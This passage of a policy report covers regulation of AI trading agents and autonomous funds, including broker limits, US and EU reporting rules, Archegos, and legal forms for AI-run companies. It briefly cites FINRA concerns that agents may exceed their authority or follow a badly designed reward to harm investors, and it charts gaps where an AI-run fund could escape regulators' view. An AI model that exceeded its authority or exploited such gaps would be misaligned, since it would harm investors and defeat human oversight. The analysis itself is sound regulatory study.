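Funds and retail customers that trade through a broker are often not investment firms under MiFID II. Brokers can give clients direct electronic access, which lets the clients send orders to an exchange using the broker's identification code. If such a client is not an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance with RTS 6. The broker must investigate the client's strategy and controls before granting access, and check every order against its own limits. This keeps a regulated firm between the client and the exchange, but the broker may know little about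 how the client's AI agent makes decisions.

The assumption that an algorithm stays the same is harder to defend. According to ESMA, algorithms must be "testable and controllable", and a firm must retest one after any material change. Retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier may count as such a change. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If weekly retraining made an agent willing to hold positions 2% larger each time, it would accept positions 2.8 times as large after a year, though no single week's change would look important enough to test.

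An agent can change its behaviour without retraining. It may write notes about which trades worked and follow those notes the next day, or start using a different data source. The firm has to record who made each material change to its software, but in these cases there may be no such person. A fund that rents its model from a large developer may also find that the developer has replaced it with a newer version.

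Testing is also less informative when an agent can respond differently to the same information. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one decision out of every 1,000. It has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 tests without one, but would make about ten in its next 10,000 live decisions. A conventional program responds to identical inputs in the same way every time, so one successful test of a situation is much stronger evidence that it will handle that situation correctly again.

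MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, and the EU's AI Act adds little. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is open to yearly review. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and a language model's explanation of its trades may not be reliable enough to meet that expectation.

Whether the assumption about staff holds depends more on how people use agents than on the technology. A trading firm could hire people to watch an agent all day, but paying them would use up much of the money it hoped to save. Retail customers with jobs cannot watch their agents all day, and RTS 6 does not require them to. The broker must monitor trading by clients with direct electronic access, but most retail customers use an ordinary online account, which usually does not count as direct access.

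Limits at the broker depend least on these assumptions. A cap of 20,000 shares works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a fixed program or an agent that revised its strategy a minute ago. It may also be the only hard limit in place. Wang and Saxena examined the published code for seven academic designs for AI trading agents and found that none enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. These were research projects without the code needed to place an order, but Wang and Saxena found that people who build trading agents copy such designs.

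The broker's limits are meant to stop mistaken orders and protect the broker from losses it cannot afford. They do not prevent a hundred funds from each selling a permitted amount at the same moment.

### What American regulators have said about agents

American regulators have so far responded to AI agents with guidance rather than new rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA is concerned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or be hard to audit. FINRA also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets.

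FINRA suggests that firms decide when a person must be involved, restrict what an agent may do, monitor its access to systems and data, and log its actions, according to Mayer Brown (2025). For generative AI in general, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) adds that firms should record which version of a model they used and when. This would help an investigator tell whether an agent's behaviour changed because its model did. But the advice is for brokerage firms, and the main growth in 2026 has been in agents that customers bring themselves.

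Other companies besides Moomoo and Robinhood introduced trading by AI agents that spring and summer. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* also lists Public at the end of March, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi later that month. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June.

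In their letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues point out that brokers' disclosures disclaim any duty to control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. They ask whether using an outside agent changes a broker's obligations, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also ask whether the SEC has studied herding among agents, and whether it has required or recommended safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs. The letter contains 13 questions, with answers due by 31 July.

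The SEC had not publicly replied to the signatories by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). The blog notes that this is not unusual, since the signatories belong to the minority party and the SEC has no legal duty to answer them. Atkins had already discussed AI agents in a May speech, saying that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. But the SEC's July regulatory agenda included no new rule on agents.

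Atkins's principle is clear when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. It is less clear when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account, because the broker can argue that it did not deploy the agent.

The Market Access Rule covers all orders that reach an exchange through a broker's access, regardless of who or what created them. A broker can disclaim responsibility for an AI agent's advice, but it must still have limits on the agent's orders. The rule applies only to securities, so it does not cover cryptocurrencies that the law does not treat as securities.

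Regulation Best Interest, a 2020 rule, requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment. A broker that only carries out an outside agent's orders can argue that it has recommended nothing, and so has no duty under the rule to make sure the trades suit the customer. That argument will be harder to make about agents that brokers build into their own apps, such as those Robinhood has since announced.

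In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology to influence investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and the letter asks it to reconsider the issues. Even that rule would have covered only technology that serves the firm's interests at the customer's expense, not an agent that is bad at trading. Such an agent could lose a customer's entire $3,000 through hundreds of small orders, all within the broker's limits.

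## Do regulators see and limit large pools of capital?

A broker's limits apply only to the orders it receives, and a fund with accounts at five brokers may look like a modest customer to each. Regulators rely on other rules to find out how large a fund is, what it owns and how much it has borrowed. Those rules depend mainly on the fund's legal form and what it buys. If the same AI agent ran two equally large pools of money, regulators could therefore know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other.

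### What a fund's manager must report

In the United States, a firm that manages hedge funds generally has to register with the SEC once it has $150 million in private funds. Registration makes some facts public, including who owns the firm and how large its funds are, and it lets the SEC inspect the firm's records.

Registered advisers above that threshold must also file a confidential report called Form PF, according to Mondaq's *SEC And CFTC Propose Rollback Of Form PF Requirements* (2026). The form covers each fund's size, borrowing and main exposures. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of American regulators, uses the data to look for systemic risk. Advisers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter and have 72 hours to report certain emergencies, such as very large losses.

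In February 2024 the SEC and CFTC adopted changes to Form PF that would have required more detail, but on 31 August 2026 they postponed them for at least the third time, to 1 July 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) notes that advisers may use the older version until then. In April 2026 the two agencies also proposed to reduce the requirements, so that only advisers with more than $1 billion in private funds would file, and only those with $10 billion in hedge funds would file quarterly. National Law Review's *Regulators Hit Reverse* reports the agencies' estimate that about half of current filers would no longer have to file, while the form would still cover roughly 94% of private fund assets.

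That tradeoff makes sense if the main danger is the failure of one giant fund. It makes less sense if the danger is many small funds making the same trade, although funds with so little of the money could cause a fire sale only in a thin market. The form also collects little information about AI. The current version covers the share of a hedge fund's assets that it manages with high-frequency trading, but not whether a person approves the trades.

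Form PF has become more important for some funds that trade futures. Their managers normally also register with the CFTC. In December 2025 the CFTC's staff waived this requirement for some SEC-registered advisers with wealthy clients, provided they file Form PF for the fund, according to Mondaq's *SEC, CFTC Propose Streamlined Form PF* (2026).

The European Union has a similar system under its directive on alternative investment fund managers. Managers need full authorisation once their funds exceed €100 million, or €500 million if the funds do not borrow and investors cannot withdraw for five years. They then report each fund's leverage and main exposures to their national regulator. Britain kept a version of these rules.

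The industry thinks regulators already know a great deal. In 2024 the hedge fund association AIMA pointed out that these American and European reports contain detailed figures on leverage, often fund by fund, including who lent the money (Finadium's *AIMA pushes back on IMF hedge fund transparency claims*). But the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still called hedge funds "inherently opaque" in October 2026, when it estimated their assets at roughly $13 trillion, up from $4 trillion in 2013 (Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny*, 2026).

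### What the owner of many shares must disclose

Another group of rules applies to anyone who buys enough shares, whatever their legal form. In the United States, an investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose this publicly, usually within five business days. Investors who want to influence the company file a longer report than passive investors do. Managers with at least $100 million of American shares must also publish a list of those shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter. By then, an agent that trades often may have sold everything on the list.

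A third rule helps the SEC trace trades. Anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day, or $200 million in a month, must register as a large trader. The SEC issues an identification number, and brokers attach it to the trader's records. This lets investigators combine one fund's trades at several brokers, but it does not show the fund's debts.

These thresholds mostly measure a stake in one company, so a diversified fund can be huge without reaching them. Suppose American listed companies are worth $70 trillion, a round figure for illustration. A fund with 4.9% of every one of them would own $3.4 trillion of shares without crossing the 5% line, though it would still appear in the quarterly lists. Two investors who agree to act together must add up their stakes, but two agents that run on the same model and happen to vote alike have made no agreement.

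American disclosure rules also have a gap for derivatives. In a total return swap, a bank pays its client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss, plus interest. The client gains or loses as an owner would, without owning the share. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so its own name appears in the records. European and British rules count most such swaps towards the disclosure threshold, but American rules generally exclude those that pay out only in cash, because they give the client no vote.

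### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 tested most of these rules at once. Archegos was a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. Bill Hwang had set it up in 2013 with his own money, after his hedge fund firm pleaded guilty to wire fraud. American law does not treat a family office as an investment adviser if it serves only one family and that family owns and controls it. The reasoning is that a family managing its own money does not need the protection that an adviser's outside clients do. Archegos therefore did not register with the SEC or file Form PF.

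Archegos made large bets on a few companies, mostly through total return swaps with several banks. According to American prosecutors, Hwang's own capital grew from about $1.5 billion to over $35 billion in the year to March 2021, and Archegos's total positions grew from $10 billion to more than $160 billion. By then Archegos had exposure to over half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS, yet it was not listed among the company's large shareholders.

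These figures imply leverage of about 4.6, which is not extreme for a hedge fund. At that level, a 22% fall in the value of the holdings wipes out the capital. The greater danger was that Archegos's holdings were so large that selling them would itself cause a fall of that size.

ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares on 22 March. Over the next four days its share price fell by more than half. The banks demanded more collateral, and Archegos could not pay. On 25 March the banks discussed a slow, coordinated sale of the shares, but each knew that the first to sell would get the best price. Several sold the next day. Goldman Sachs, one of the first, reported no significant loss. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion and Nomura nearly $3 billion, according to The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. ESMA's *Newsletter May 2022* (2022)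 put total losses at more than $10 billion.

### What nobody could see, and what Credit Suisse could

Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos but not the total, or that other banks held much the same shares for the same client. Archegos executives lied about this when banks asked, and in 2024 a New York jury convicted the firm's founder, Bill Hwang, and its finance chief of fraud. American regulators had no systematic reports on such swaps when Archegos collapsed in March 2021, because reporting became mandatory only that November.

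European regulators had more information than they used. Banks in the EU must report their derivatives trades, and ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) uses those reports to track a steep rise in Archegos's concentrated positions in February and March 2021. That analysis was done a year later, when the researchers knew which client to look for. According to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), an article in Risk.net, only supervisors, not the banks, had access to the reports that would have shown the whole position.

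Better data alone would not have been enough to limit Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos. *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*, a summary of the bank's own inquiry, describes the bank's limit on its potential loss from Archegos in a severe market fall. By 16 July 2020 the potential loss was over $600 million, more than 240% of the limit. Six days later it was $828 million. Archegos stayed over the limit in almost every week until it defaulted.

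The way the bank collected margin, the collateral that protects a lender, made this worse. The penalty notice from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority says the bank fixed the margin when each swap began, so leverage changed as prices moved. For example, a client might put up $7.5 million for a swap on $100 million of shares. If the shares double, the bank pays the client the $100 million gain and still holds only $7.5 million against a position of $200 million. At the start, a 7.5% fall would have used up the margin, but now a 3.75% fall is enough. BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in the run-up to the collapse.

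An AI agent with a carelessly written mandate could build a similar position without deceiving anyone. It would only need several banks that wanted its business and did not ask what it held elsewhere.

### What has changed since 2021

Most of the response has concerned banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and FSB's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) lists the changes. American supervisors reminded banks how to manage the risk that a client defaults, and an international committee of bank supervisors issued new guidelines in December 2024. The United States also largely completed its rules on swaps linked to shares. Regulators can now see these trades, but the public still cannot see who holds the swaps. In December 2021 the SEC proposed making investors disclose large swap positions publicly but never adopted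 the rule.

Family offices are still exempt from registering with the SEC. A 2021 bill in Congress would have removed the exemption for those with more than $750 million, but it did not become law. Regulators would have to find a family office like Archegos through its lenders' reports.

The FSB made nine recommendations in July 2025, asking authorities to monitor leverage outside banks, fill gaps in their data and act on the risks they find. The recommendations are not binding, and each country can choose its own measures.

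FSB (2025) planned a test case to find out how much of the data problem regulators could solve. It covers hedge funds and other investors that borrow to trade government bonds, and a report was due by mid-2026. This is an important market to start with. Hedge funds had borrowed almost $3 trillion through repos, about a quarter of their assets, according to *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026). In a repo, a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, so the bond serves as collateral for a loan. Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo* reported that a few hedge funds accounted for more than 90% of net repo borrowing against British government bonds in late 2025.

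The FSB missed its deadline, which Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets* attributes to inconsistent definitions, missing data and laws against sharing information across borders. In mid-November the FSB was preparing to consult the industry on practical ways to report leverage, a process likely to run into 2027. Funds still spread their borrowing over several banks, and no bank necessarily sees the total. Archegos's banks had the same blind spot, and it now affects sovereign bond markets, which governments depend on.

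National regulators also have gaps in their data. The Bank of England can now combine data on derivatives and repos to estimate hedge funds' leverage. But it reported in July that it still had incomplete data on foreign funds and limited knowledge of who ultimately holds British government bonds.

### Limits on borrowing

The limit that reaches the most investors is margin. A lender that requires collateral worth more than the loan restricts how much anyone can borrow, and the difference, as a share of the collateral, is the haircut. If the haircut is h, the most leverage a fund can have is:

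L = 1/h

With a haircut of 2%, a fund can buy $100 of bonds with $2 of its own money, so its leverage is 50. A haircut of zero sets no limit on leverage. The FSB found near-zero haircuts on government bonds before the market turmoil of March 2020 in the United States and September 2022 in Britain. For ordinary loans to buy American shares, the Federal Reserve has long required buyers to put up half the price. This limits leverage to 2 at the time of purchase, but funds can avoid the limit by using swaps.

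Margin rules apply to the loan or the derivative, so they also cover investors that no regulator supervises, which would include an unregistered autonomous fund. But lenders tend to ask for more margin when markets are already falling, which adds to forced selling. In March 2020, the initial margin that British clearing houses required rose by around 31%, to £58 billion, according to the Bank of England.

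Regulators can also cap a fund's own leverage. An American mutual fund that borrows from banks must keep assets worth at least three times its debt, which limits its assets to 1.5 times its equity. Hedge funds sold only to wealthy investors are exempt from this rule. In the EU, national authorities can cap the leverage of a hedge fund or other alternative fund if they judge this necessary for financial stability.

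Ireland and Luxembourg used EU law this way after September 2022, when funds that managed bonds for British pension schemes had to sell so many that the Bank of England intervened. Such funds must now be able to survive a three-percentage-point rise in bond yields. If a fund's bonds lose about 10% of their value for each point, it would lose 30% of its assets, so its leverage has to stay below about 3.3.

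The FSB notes that such caps are uncommon for hedge funds with several complex strategies. Under a single cap, $100 of safe short-term bonds counts the same as $100 of volatile shares, so a fund could take more risk without exceeding the cap by moving borrowed money from bonds to shares. Caps can also discourage funds from buying when others are selling. Regulators can apply them only to the types of fund that the law defines.

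### Limits on size

Rules on size mostly limit how much of a particular asset a fund may hold. American position limits cap how many futures a speculator may hold in each of 25 physical commodities, such as wheat or crude oil. They are meant to stop anyone from cornering a market. A fund that reaches the limit for wheat can still buy maize futures.

Merger review works similarly. Investors must notify the American competition authorities before buying voting shares that would bring their holding in a company above a set value, which was $126.4 million in 2025 and rises most years. The authorities can challenge a purchase that may substantially reduce competition. But an investor that buys up to 10% of a company and has no plans to influence it is usually exempt, so the fund with 4.9% of every company could avoid this review too.

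The broadest American power is designation, which lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve then sets stricter standards for the company. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) explains the legal test, which a company meets if its distress or its activities could threaten American financial stability. Size is one factor among several, including how closely the company is connected to the rest of the financial system, so a huge fund with no debts might not meet the test even though a smaller one that owed money to every large bank could.

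FSOC seldom uses this power. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and all had lost the label by the end of 2018. It has designated no others for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In March 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose guidance that would address risky activities before individual companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). It would consider an individual company only if other regulators could not or did not deal with the risk. Debevoise expects this to lengthen the process (*Back to the Future*, 2026). The guidance was not yet final in mid-July (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT*, 2026) and still appears not to be final as of early December.

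FSOC's process is slow, which makes it a poor defence against a fire sale. It might suit a fund that grows over decades, because FSOC would have years to act. But FSOC's test concerns financial stability, and a fund could own a tenth of the world's wealth without being unstable.

None of these rules caps wealth, and no general cap appears to exist elsewhere in American, British or EU law. Taxes on wealth or inheritance can slow a fortune's growth, but they set no maximum. The closest limits are in banking. An American bank may not buy another financial company if the two together would have more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities, though it may grow past 10% by itself. In 2018 the Federal Reserve went further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its controls. That cap lasted seven years. The Federal Reserve imposed it in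 response to the mistreatment of customers, not the bank's size, and could do so only because it supervised the bank.

### The same $2 billion in three settings

Suppose an AI agent in the United States runs a $2 billion pool of capital. The pool could be a hedge fund whose manager is registered with the SEC, a family office, or a crypto project's treasury that holds only coins in its own wallets.

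| Duty or limit | Registered hedge fund | Family office | Crypto treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with the SEC as an adviser | Yes | No | Usually not, if it holds no securities |
| File Form PF | Quarterly | No | No |
| List American shares every quarter | Yes, above $100 million | Yes, above $100 million | No, because it has none |
| Disclose stakes above 5% | Yes | Yes | No, because it has none |
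| Register as a large trader | Yes, if it trades enough shares | Yes, if it trades enough shares | No |
| Obey federal commodity position limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they do not cover coins |
| Post margin | When it borrows or uses derivatives | When it borrows or uses derivatives | When it borrows, on the lender's terms |
| Stay under a legal cap on the fund's total leverage | No | No | No |
| Notify large purchases of companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it makes any |
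| Face designation as systemically important | Possible, but very unlikely | Possible, but very unlikely | Unclear without a company to designate |

Under the April proposal, a hedge fund adviser with $2 billion would file Form PF once a year instead of every quarter. An agent can change a portfolio completely in far less than a year.

The family office has the same duties as the hedge fund when it buys shares, but almost none when it uses swaps. Replacing its human traders with an AI agent would probably not affect its exemption, as long as the family still owned and controlled the firm. It could lose the exemption if it took money from a family friend.

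A crypto treasury holds its coins in wallets on a public blockchain, a shared record of payments between wallets. Anyone can look up how many coins a wallet holds and see each payment within minutes, which is more than any hedge fund discloses. But the record does not name the person who controls a wallet, and a treasury can divide its coins among thousands of wallets.

The treasury can also borrow without a bank. Lending programs on a blockchain accept coins as collateral and sell them automatically if their price falls too far. If a program lends 75% of the collateral's value, an agent can borrow, buy more coins, pledge those and borrow again. Each loan is three quarters of the last, so an agent starting with $2 billion could in principle hold $8 billion of coins, a leverage of 4. The program's developers or users set the 75% limit, and a regulator may have no control over it.

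## Who is liable when a fund has no human owner or manager?

A regulator that wants to fine a crypto treasury, or a trader who wants to sue it, needs a defendant. The defendant must be a human being or a legal person, such as a company, which can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI system is neither, so a court cannot order it to pay for a loss it causes.

Since 2014, lawyers have argued about whether someone could set up a company that software runs and nobody owns. American courts have had to decide who pays when an organisation run partly by code breaks the law. Several state legislatures have declared that AI can never be a legal person, while Delaware is considering a new type of company with an AI agent as its manager.

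### Controlling money without owning it

Software can control money that it does not own. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) pointed out that a program with its own crypto wallet can do business without a financial link to any person or company. But the program cannot sue to recover coins from a thief who copies the wallet's key, and it cannot sign a lease that a court would enforce.

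Suppose a company owns $10 million of shares, and its rules oblige it to make whatever trades an AI agent chooses. The company is the legal owner and the defendant in any lawsuit, but the agent decides what happens to the money. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, accepts that software is not a legal person today. He argues that a company's rules can still give software many of a legal person's powers, because a contract can tie the company's actions to the output of any program.

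### A company with no members

Bayern's plan uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. Its owners, called members, normally risk only the money they put in. An operating agreement sets the company's rules, and the law lets members write almost anything they like in it. The plan has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
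3. The member transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The member resigns without naming a successor.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. The 90-day rule is not on that list, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can cancel it. The company would then continue indefinitely under rules that nobody has authority to amend.

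Critics reply that legislators meant the 90 days as time to find a new member, and that no court would treat a drafting oversight as permission for an ownerless company. Bayern (2019) defends his reading of the statutes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. His second answer, in a blog post for Oxford's law faculty (Bayern, 2019), does not depend on that reading. He asked what difference a member would make if a contract prevented that person from changing the agreement. An LLC could also have thousands of members who may act only if they all agree, so in practice they would never act.

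The second answer is stronger. If a court required a human member, the founder could recruit someone with no power and no share of the profits. A victim could then name a person connected with the fund but would probably collect nothing from them, because an LLC's members are not usually liable for its debts.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. That does not rule out Bayern's plan, in which a human starts the company and then leaves. But Delaware law normally dissolves an LLC that has no members unless a new one joins in time, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC that someone has abused. No court appears to have ruled on an LLC set up the way Bayern describes.

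### States that compete for companies

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) treats Bayern's idea as a warning. States earn fees from the companies that register with them, and a company can move its registration quickly and cheaply. If one state refused to register companies controlled by algorithms, those companies could register in another. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run, so a single permissive state might be enough to let such companies operate across the country.

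LoPucki (2021) repeated the warning and added that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. A state that banned companies without human controllers would therefore struggle to find them. LoPucki fears that these companies could hide what they are while they grow rich and do harm.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. The investor Mark Cuban advised any governor who wants more revenue to let people incorporate with an AI agent, because "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, sees his state's plan as a way to earn more registration fees by offering protection from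 liability. A spokesperson for Argentina's president said that a similar bill there would make the country attractive to automated companies.

But competition has not yet produced a company without people. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains that each company created under the Argentine bill would need a human administrator to oversee it, although President Javier Milei promoted the bill as creating "non-human corporations". Delaware's plan requires an owner. The US Congress could also end the competition between states by passing a national law. In October 2026 James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded Delaware's documents on its plan, and Burns warned that a federal takeover of company law could destroy the state's business. LoPucki seems to be right about what states could gain, but so far they seem to have given up less than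 he predicted.

### Ooki DAO

The closest thing to a lawsuit against an autonomous fund involves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Despite the name, people who hold digital tokens make a DAO's main decisions by voting on how to run software and manage money on a blockchain.

A company called bZeroX ran software that let anyone with a crypto wallet bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the code, suspend trading or send money to users. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, thought the transfer would put the business out of regulators' reach. The software kept working as before, and its fees went into the DAO's treasury.

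In September 2022, the CFTC settled with the founders and sued the DAO. Outside groups, including large crypto investors, argued that the DAO was not the kind of organisation the law could hold liable. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). American commodities law applies to any "person", which includes an association, and he found that the CFTC had adequately alleged that the DAO was an association. He ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law, take down its website and pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

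The CFTC called the decision against Ooki DAO a "wake-up call" for anyone who hopes to avoid the law by forming a DAO, Baker McKenzie's *Court holds DAO may be sued as person* (2023) reports. The decision is a weak precedent because Ooki DAO never defended itself, so the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true. Anyone who appeared for the DAO risked identifying themselves as a member, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

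The judgment also named the DAO rather than individual token holders, so collecting the money was a separate problem. The judge thought closing the website might be the only way to make his order effective, but an AI agent that trades directly on a blockchain does not need a website.

### The private suits against bZx and Lido

In November 2021 a hacker tricked a developer at the same organisation, then called bZx DAO, and stole about $55 million. Users who lost money sued the DAO, its founders and some of its investors for negligence. In March 2023 another federal court in California ruled that the users had adequately alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, as Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* recounts.

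People can form a general partnership without meaning to, by running a business together for profit. Each partner is then personally liable for all the partnership's debts. If three partners owe $30 million and only one has any money, the creditor can pursue that partner for the whole sum.

A second suit concerned Lido DAO, which pools customers' coins to earn rewards on the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and claimed they were unregistered securities. Lido's side argued that it was only software and could not be sued, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). The court disagreed and again found it plausible that the DAO was a partnership.

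The court also considered which of Lido's investors might be partners. It kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. It dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance or had said it would (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025)). These early rulings in both cases allowed claims to proceed but did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

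In all three cases the courts looked for people who had taken part in decisions, but an autonomous fund might have none. If its token holders never vote because an agent decides everything, each holder looks more like Robot Ventures than like Paradigm. A victim would then have to pursue whoever built or launched the agent.

In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of crypto payments. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block parts of the code that nobody could alter or switch off, because nobody owned them and so they were not property. The developers could still be prosecuted, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

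### Statutes that offer a legal form

Token holders can avoid a partner's liability by giving their organisation a recognised legal form. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, and Vermont, Tennessee and Utah have also passed laws for such organisations. Wyoming added a non-profit form in 2024. The Argentine and Delaware proposals would extend legal recognition from organisations whose code carries out votes to those whose decisions are made by AI.

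| Legal form | Who decides | Who must stand behind it | Who normally pays its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Members, or members together with code | At least one member | The company |
| Wyoming non-profit DAO | Members, who may use code | At least 100 members | The association |
| Argentine automated company (bill) | AI, with human supervision | A human administrator | The company |
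| Delaware artificial intelligence company (draft) | An AI agent | One member, either a person or a Delaware entity | The company |

Wyoming requires a DAO LLC to use code that someone can update, which rules out a fund whose code nobody can change. A DAO LLC also dissolves if it takes no action for a year, but one run by an agent that trades daily would avoid this.

Delaware's draft gives software the largest role. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would let approved applicants each create a company managed by an AI agent, in a 30-month trial. The member would have to be able to shut the agent down, and the company would have to tell anyone it deals with about the member's protection from liability. The legislature could consider the bill when it returns in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom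 E5* (2026).

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is a problem for any lawsuit over an AI manager. Under the draft, courts would presume that an agent intended the results a prudent person would have foreseen, and that the company knew whatever the agent could work out from its training.

The member would owe nothing for the company's debts unless the member failed to keep enough capital in the company or used the company to break the law or commit fraud, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. The company has enough capital if its assets exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by the state. If the minimum were $1 million, a company holding $50 million of shares and owing $45 million would pass with $4 million to spare, but would fail after an 8% fall in the shares. The member's liability could then depend on whether a court blames the member for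 a sudden trading loss.

It is unclear whether an investment fund could use the new form. WHYY quotes the draft as allowing any lawful purpose except banking, while Delaware Public Media reports that it excludes financial services. Members of the committee behind the plan have mentioned financial technology as an area where they would approve applicants.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability lies, not to shield anyone from it. In Fortune (2026), she and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued that a legal identity gives victims a clear entity to sue for damages.

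Having a clear defendant to sue helps a victim only if that defendant has money. An ordinary LLC already protects its members from liability, but a human manager who personally defrauds or injures someone can still be liable. An AI manager has no savings, so replacing the human removes one possible source of compensation. The capital requirement is meant to make up for this, but the state had not announced the minimum amount.

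### Where the law still needs a person

A trust has no members, but it is not usually a legal person, so a trustee must own its assets and use them for the beneficiaries. An AI agent cannot be the trustee because it cannot own anything. If a trustee dies or resigns, a court can appoint another. Trustees may let an agent choose the investments, but they remain responsible for selecting it carefully and checking its work. In England, trustees who delegate investment decisions must also write a policy for the manager to follow and keep it under review.

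A trust also needs someone who can enforce it. For a private trust that is normally a beneficiary, and for a charity it is a public official. A trust whose only purpose was to make a fund as large as possible would probably fail in England, because nobody could sue the trustee for breaking its terms. The Cayman Islands allow some trusts with a purpose but no beneficiaries, but only if there is an "enforcer" who has the right to sue the trustee.

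The fiduciary duties of loyalty and care are weaker for companies. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, but the manager of an LLC need not be, and the LLC's operating agreement can remove most of the manager's fiduciary duties. Any duties that remain are little use without someone to enforce them, and a company with no members has no investor to sue when the agent wastes its money. Outsiders can still sue over harm to themselves, and an adviser owes its clients duties under federal law regardless of the operating agreement.

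Beneficial-ownership rules are meant to identify the people who really own or control a company. American banks must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A fund with five equal members has no owner who reaches the threshold, but it must still name someone who runs it. A company with an AI manager and no members could not truthfully name anyone, so it would have trouble opening a bank account. It might hire a human to fill the role on paper, and the bank could find this hard to detect.

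Government registers are less strict. A 2021 American law would have required most companies to report their owners and controllers to the Treasury, addressing part of LoPucki's complaint, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. British companies must publish the names of people with significant control, but a company with no such person can file a statement that it has none. EU rules require a company with no identifiable owner to name its senior managers instead, so an AI-run company would need at least one human manager to comply.

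### Laws against AI personhood

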